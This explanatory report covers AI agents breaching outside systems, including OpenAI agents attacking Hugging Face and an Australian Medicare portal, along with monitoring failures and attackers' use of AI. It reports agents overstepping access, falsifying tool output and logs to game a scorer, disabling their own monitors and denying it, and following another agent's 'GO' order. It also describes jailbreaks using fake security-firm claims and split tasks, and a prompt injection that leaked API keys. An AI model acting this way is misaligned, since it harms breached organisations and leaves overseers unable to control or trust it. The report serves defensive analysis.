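OpenAI invited two outside organisations to study the agents' behaviour: METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI (METR and Redwood Research, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack (Greenblatt, 2026, in the same report).

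Within hours, the agents had found a general way to get the flags by cheating. But they had also read the paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the automatic scorer might reject a flag obtained that way. Judging by their written reasoning, their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it or tamper with it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had found the flag, so the break-in didn't improve the agents' scores.

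In more than 7% of the transcripts, agents deliberately falsified the output of a tool call, though the examples were easily noticed tests. They also tried to edit records of what they had done. Greenblatt writes that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They were mostly hiding what they did from the scorer, but a method for falsifying a transcript would work on a human reader too.

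Hard tasks played a large part in the incident. Before it, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed there as a previously solved one. This is what one would expect if impossible tasks make agents break rules, but it doesn't prove that they do, because agents with solvable tasks had less reason to ask for help.

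The agents didn't all behave alike. Some read the message board, called the activity unethical in their reasoning and left. Another hesitated because attacking Hugging Face seemed unauthorised, then went ahead when a second agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. This resembles a hijacking, except that the instruction came from another agent with no more authority than the one that followed it.

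### Missed warnings

OpenAI didn't know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, despite having received warnings, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). In late May, a team saw an agent using a message board. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and OpenAI says its responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that there was no need to stop it. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and connected the two the next day.

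OpenAI limited METR and Redwood's investigation to the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July, so they didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage or the agents' continued attacks on OpenAI's own systems up to 19 July. The public has to rely on OpenAI's account of these.

### The Medicare portal

A smaller breach had already happened in Australia. On 19 June, Canberra time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs these events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

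The agent read some of the portal's internal files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", while Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation "obviously unacceptable". Both descriptions seem fair, because the portal held aggregate statistics, but the agent got in after being refused access and could write to a government server.

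OpenAI and the Australian government were both slow to detect the breach. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, while reviewing past runs, but didn't email Services Australia until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The government is investigating why its own systems didn't detect the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

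### Nineteen published cases

By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most dated from May or June and that OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. The four newest cases all happened in June, and OpenAI rated two of them "critical".

In one critical case, an agent got past a block on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data, though it repeatedly questioned in its written reasoning whether this was ethical. In a less severe case, a model paid for something it needed with a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers hadn't given it. It had found the wallet's publicly available details and reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

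Some of the 19 cases aren't break-ins. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* describes a research model that wrote instructions into its own notes to disregard its normal constraints. OpenAI published selected examples and may have missed others, so dividing 19 by the billions of runs it reviewed wouldn't give a reliable rate.

OpenAI also hasn't always disclosed such events itself. In September, outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki, and the company then acknowledged that it hadn't disclosed this, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

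The company's list of incidents may be long partly because it looks for and publishes more of them than other companies do. CBS News reports that Anthropic's models hacked into three organisations during testing. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies.

### Do newer models overstep less?

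Anthropic's tests suggest a steep fall. The company put its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping it. Help Net Security reports how often each model used credentials or files from outside:

| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
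| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is about four scenarios and could easily be chance, but the drop from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 is far too large to be chance. The sandbox was deliberately weak, so the test measures whether a model will leave it when it can. Ordinary work seldom requires an escape, so the rates there should be lower.

The main doubt is whether Mythos 5.2, the newest model, behaves the same way when it doesn't suspect a test. It voiced such suspicions more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. If, without those suspicions, it would overstep as often as Mythos 5.1 did, then suspicion would have to prevent about 85% of the breaches it would otherwise commit (1 − 3.1/21). That is a large effect, but a task that can be solved only by escaping is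 itself a hint that the model is being tested. Anthropic could check by comparing how often the model overstepped when it voiced suspicion and when it didn't, though a model may also suspect a test without writing it down.

OpenAI's latest results are less encouraging. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted in the blogger Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports scores similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most alignment tests and more signs that the model recognises when it is being tested. It is also better in some tests at evading monitors of its written reasoning, and more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports.

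### Why do agents do this?

One possible explanation is over-persistence, meaning that training has taught the model to keep trying past the point where a person would stop. The unsolved tasks at ExploitGym fit this well, as does the Medicare agent, which was refused at one institution and tried the next. Training may also have rewarded rule-breaking directly. OpenAI found that attempts to search for hidden files and probe the system rose during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner quoted by Forlini, explains that a scoring program that misses a cheat can reward the model anyway, which makes the model more likely to repeat it.

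If this is right, a practitioner can reduce the risk by giving the agent an acceptable way to fail. They can instruct it to stop and report when it is blocked, and use the harness to cap how long it works. OpenAI says that agents using an extremely large amount of reasoning were the main drivers of the July incident.

Another possible explanation is loose permissions and missing safeguards. OpenAI had given many separate runs the same credential for the internal service, so agents that should have been isolated could leave each other messages. It had also left its production safeguards off. In a test built after the incident, using the ordinary ChatGPT harness and system prompt could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. This is encouraging for customers, who normally use a model with such protections, although OpenAI doesn't report the remaining rate.

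Permissions are a better explanation of how far the agents got than of why they tried. The agents also exploited previously unknown flaws, so a correctly configured sandbox might still have failed. Least privilege is still worthwhile under this reading, but the owner should assume that a capable agent will test its restrictions and sometimes find a way past them.

The more worrying interpretation is that a model that gets around restrictions has a basic defect in the goals it has learned. Zvi argues in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* that a model which circumvents its instructions to finish a task is "fundamentally misaligned", even if developers can reduce the number of incidents. In July, some agents stopped working on their own tasks and gathered access and credentials for the group. These would be useful for almost any goal.

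Two later cases also fit this reading, though not conclusively. In early October, two agents doing internal coding work at OpenAI interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems that monitor them, and one then denied doing so. According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI thinks the behavior could be "benign" over-persistence. But CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* reports that the company hasn't ruled out a specific tendency to evade monitoring.

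Over-persistence is the explanation with the most direct support, because the agents' reasoning kept returning to the task and its scorer. These cases show little sign of a lasting aim unrelated to any task. But written reasoning is an imperfect guide to why a model acts, and a breach is harmful whatever the motive. An experiment could test this explanation by giving agents an easy task, rewarding them for stopping when blocked, and leaving a credential they don't need within reach. If they still took it, persistence would be a poor explanation.

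### The agent as an insider

Practitioners can act before settling this. An agent with a valid login is in the position of an employee, and companies already have controls for employees who exceed their authority. Some of these controls need adapting, because the prospect of dismissal doesn't deter an agent and one model may run in hundreds of copies that share its weaknesses.

Each agent should have its own credentials, so that the logs show which agent acted. The logs should be stored where the agent can't change them. In July, agents altered some action logs. Greenblatt reports no successful edits to the source of the transcripts, however, which is one reason investigators could reconstruct events.

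Monitoring helps if somebody acts on it. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though it has since improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. Its responders must now pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A rule like that might have stopped the run after the alert of 27 June.

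OpenAI offers customers a monitor that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions asynchronously, so a harmful action may finish before the monitor flags it. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* warns that the monitor can miss problems and advises developers to keep human approval for consequential actions.

None of this protects an organisation from somebody else's agent. Services Australia hadn't deployed the agent that entered its portal and couldn't limit the agent's permissions. To the agency, the breach was an ordinary intrusion through a flaw in an old system, and the government responded by asking for the data to be moved to a better-protected site.

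## How much do attackers gain from using AI themselves?

Attackers gain mostly speed and volume from AI, while their methods stay much the same. In 2026 one person using AI agents broke into at least 14 organisations, a job that would once have taken a team. It is less clear how much AI has shortened the time between a flaw's disclosure and its first use in an attack, because most of the decrease came before capable agents existed.

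### Why ordinary break-ins count as an AI threat

The target of these attacks may be any computer, including one with no AI on it. Practitioners still count them among AI threats, and rank them near the top in surveys that offer them as an answer, because AI changes how soon and how cheaply an attacker can use every other weakness. An attack is worth making if

p × V > c

where p is the chance of success, V is what the attacker would gain and c is the cost of trying. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) argues that AI lowers the cost and leaves the gain largely unchanged, so targets that were once barely worth attacking become worthwhile.

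Attacking with AI can cost very little. Deccan Chronicle's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (2026) describes a hacker who allegedly used AI agents to breach more than 100 companies' websites. Researchers estimated the campaign cost about $5,000, or less than $50 per company. Attackers can also make somebody else pay for the model. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that Google's incident response firm, Mandiant, handled several cases in which intruders ran models on a victim's cloud account. Some victims' bills passed $100,000 in one day.

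### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, describes a framework that the group had built around Claude Code and ordinary hacking tools. An attack went through these stages:

1. A human operator entered a target, such as a technology company, a bank or a government agency.
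2. Claude mapped the target's systems and looked for flaws.
3. Claude wrote an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw, and checked that it would work. The operator reviewed the findings and approved the attack.
4. Claude collected passwords and certificates inside the network and tested what they opened. The operator authorised access to the most sensitive systems.
5. Claude searched databases and sorted the contents by their value to a spy. The operator decided what to take.
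6. Claude wrote notes that let another operator carry on.

Claude's training should have made it refuse to help, but the operators got around this by claiming to work for security firms that were testing defences, and by splitting the attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes. The estimate covers running the attacks but not preparing them. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, says in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the hardest part was building the framework, which people did. He thinks the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without Claude.

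The group targeted about 30 organisations, but Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. Claude also invented findings, such as credentials that didn't work, and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

Outside experts criticised how little Anthropic had published. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont pointed out that the attackers used only off-the-shelf techniques, which defenders can already detect. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, wrote that nobody could tell which tasks AI had really accelerated. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* also criticises Anthropic for leaving out indicators of compromise, the addresses and file traces that let other organisations check whether the same group has attacked them. Klein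 replied that Anthropic had shared them privately.

The complaint about missing evidence is fair. Beaumont's objection about familiar techniques is weaker, because Anthropic mainly claimed that a few people could now do the work of many.

### Larger cases in 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report gives more detail and does include indicators of compromise. The table compares three of its cases with the 2025 campaign.

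| Attackers | Organisations targeted | What they obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-sponsored group (2025) | About 30 | A handful of intrusions |
| Russian-speaking spies | More than 20 | Mail from at least eight organisations, and over 300,000 national identity records |
| Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates | About 50 | Student data, citizen records and access to a retailer's live systems |
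| One French-speaking hacktivist | 42 | Internal access to at least 14 |

The Russian-speaking group used agents to monitor whether security products detected its malware. When one did, the agents rewrote the malware until it was no longer detected. Attackers used to have to rework or replace a tool each time defenders learned to recognise it, and automating the rewrites saves them much of that work.

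Criminals also used AI to attack many companies. A suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The attacker then copied login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work.

These are Anthropic's most notable cases, not typical ones, and the company sees only what attackers do through Claude. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) summarises a broader study of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity. The most common use was building tools such as malware, which occurred in 67.3% of the accounts. Even in the September cases, people usually chose the targets and decided how to make money, and none of the attacks depended on an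 entirely new technique. In several of the most serious attacks, a person directed every step.

Some of these attackers also targeted AI systems. A Russian-speaking criminal planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing sandbox, which revealed the vendor's API keys. The attacker used the keys to continue the intrusion and tried similar techniques on about thirty AI companies in four days. This is one of the few public accounts of a prompt injection in which a real victim lost something valuable.

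### An attack with nobody at the keyboard

In September 2026 Google had not yet seen an attack that was autonomous from start to finish, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*. Two months later Google described a system called exploit_agent, found by its investigators on a server the attackers had left exposed. Without needing human approval at any step, the system compares the code of popular web applications before and after a patch, works out which flaw the patch fixes, writes an exploit and runs it.

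*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) presents this as an attack run end to end by AI. Google's own wording, as quoted by Help Net Security, covers only the discovery and exploitation of flaws. The server also held scripts for guessing passwords and keeping control of hacked websites, but that doesn't show that an AI decided when to use them. A configuration file labeled the system a "pilot".

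Less skilled attackers can download similar systems. The FBI warned in November that criminals had been using one, ARTEX, since at least August. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) quotes the FBI as saying that ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" attack several targets at once. Google notes that these tools are noisy and leave traces that make them easier to catch, though it expects them to become stealthier.

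### From a known flaw to a break-in

Tests of AI models usually measure only one of the abilities involved in an attack. Finding a flaw means identifying code that does something its author didn't intend. Writing a working exploit means turning that flaw into control over a particular version of the program, despite any protections around it. An intrusion also requires a victim who runs that version, a way to reach it over the network, and a route from there to something worth stealing.

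Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery benchmark tests how well models find 1,829 vulnerabilities already listed in the public CVE catalogue. Help Net Security reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of them, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. Because the flaws are public, a model may have read about some of them in training, and the score doesn't show how many false alarms it raised. An unnamed security firm's experience is better evidence of new discoveries. Every other leading model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found.

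OpenAI's models had together solved 700 of the 898 exploit tasks in ExploitGym before the break-in at Hugging Face. The UK AI Security Institute confirmed that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, could carry out multi-stage attacks on a network by itself, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*.

Most attackers don't have these models in the form the testers used. Anthropic gives Mythos to organisations it has vetted, and the public version, Fable, blocks requests to write exploits. The company found no malicious cyber activity on either model in its September cases, which involved its smaller or older models. Scores for the strongest model therefore probably overstate what an ordinary criminal can do today.

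AI-written exploits often don't work. After PHP's developers patched two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared online. Most were useless, but defenders still had to check them.

### How much faster do attackers use new flaws?

Google measures the average time between the release of a patch and the first attack on the flaw it fixes. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the average as 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. The average can be negative because it includes *zero-days*, flaws that attackers exploit before a patch exists.

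Of the 70-day fall, 64 days came by 2024, when AI agents could do little hacking. In *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's annual review, Kutscher (2026) doesn't consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. Criminals had also become faster by specialising. Some groups break in and pass the access to others, who steal data or demand a ransom. The median time for this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, largely because the first group now installs the second group's software in advance.

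The figures for 2026 are more consistent with AI helping attackers. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) reports that exploited flaws rose from 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 a month between January and August 2026. Zero-days rose from eight a month to 11. If the totals include the zero-days, exploited flaws that already had a patch rose from about 2.5 a month to seven.

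The rise in zero-days came almost entirely from August, which had 22. The other seven months averaged about nine, hardly more than the monthly average in 2025. Google warns that a single campaign or a vendor's release schedule can swing such small counts.

Attacks on patched flaws jumped, as one would expect if attackers were using AI to study patches, but Google calls this explanation only "possible". Attackers also had more flaws to choose from, with or without AI. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Attackers exploited 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026.

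A fast attack is weak evidence by itself that the attackers used AI. An AI agent run by the company Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote access software, and one group of attackers exploited it within four days of disclosure. The only known use of AI in that case was by defenders. The attack on LiteLLM's database flaw came even sooner after the flaw's global listing, but the flaw was an ordinary SQL injection, which can be exploited without AI.

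The PaperCut campaign is a stronger case. In August, attackers hit hundreds of organisations through two flaws in PaperCut's print management software, starting four days after the flaws were disclosed. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* reports that the attackers probably used AI to build and test the exploits and to compile the list of targets.

AI therefore probably explains part of the rise in 2026 and very little of the earlier fall. Google could test this by publishing the time from patch to first attack for each year, excluding zero-days. A sudden drop in that figure in 2026 would be much clearer evidence of AI's effect than an average that zero-days pull below zero.

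### Defenders with the same models

Software makers can use these models to find flaws before attackers do. Mozilla got early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which found 271 bugs in its Firefox browser. An older model, Opus 4.6, had found 22. Mozilla fixed the 271 bugs in a single release in April 2026. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla made 423 security fixes in total that month, about as many as in the previous 14 months.

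Many of the 271 Firefox vulnerabilities were probably minor. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities*, Mozilla's official notice credited Claude with only three of the more than 40 vulnerabilities catalogued in that release. Mozilla also said that an elite human researcher could have found every bug that Claude did. Still, AI bug reports had improved quickly. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* says that just a few months earlier, they were mostly "unwanted slop" that took up maintainers' time.

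Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, argues that a program's defects are finite and that defenders can now find them all. Later results make it hard to tell how close Firefox is to that point. Brian Grinstead, a Mozilla engineer, says each round has left fewer and subtler bugs, but Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1. If stronger models keep finding flaws that their predecessors missed, it will matter a great deal whether attackers or defenders get each new model first.

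Fixing more flaws also means publishing more patches, and a system like exploit_agent can study each one. Craig Costello, a computer scientist quoted in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, notes that a patch is public immediately but protects only those who have installed it.

### Which organisations does this leave exposed?

Organisations that take weeks to install updates are the most obvious losers, especially those that run their own websites on common software. Small organisations may have relied on not being worth an attacker's time, but that offers little protection when a break-in costs less than $50. Volunteers who maintain software are also at a disadvantage if they lack access to the strongest models and have to sort through faulty AI-generated bug reports.

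Devices at the edge of a network, such as routers and remote access gateways, are a particular weak point. They accounted for 14% of the flaws exploited in 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). Kutscher says they typically can't run the detection software that companies use on laptops and servers, so an intruder may stay on them for months.

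Fast patching covers only part of the risk. Exploits started 32% of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025, while others began with methods such as voice phishing. The Binance theft began with a tampered installer and a fake job offer, which no patch would have stopped. Most of the ShinyHunters intrusions started with stolen passwords and keys, so using short-lived credentials and limiting what each one can access helps against these attackers as well as against hijacked agents.

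Moving to cloud services solves the patching problem for many small organisations, because large providers often fix flaws on their own servers before customers hear of them. But it also gives attackers a reason to concentrate on the providers, since one breach can reach many customers. A breach at one software company affected 200 of them.
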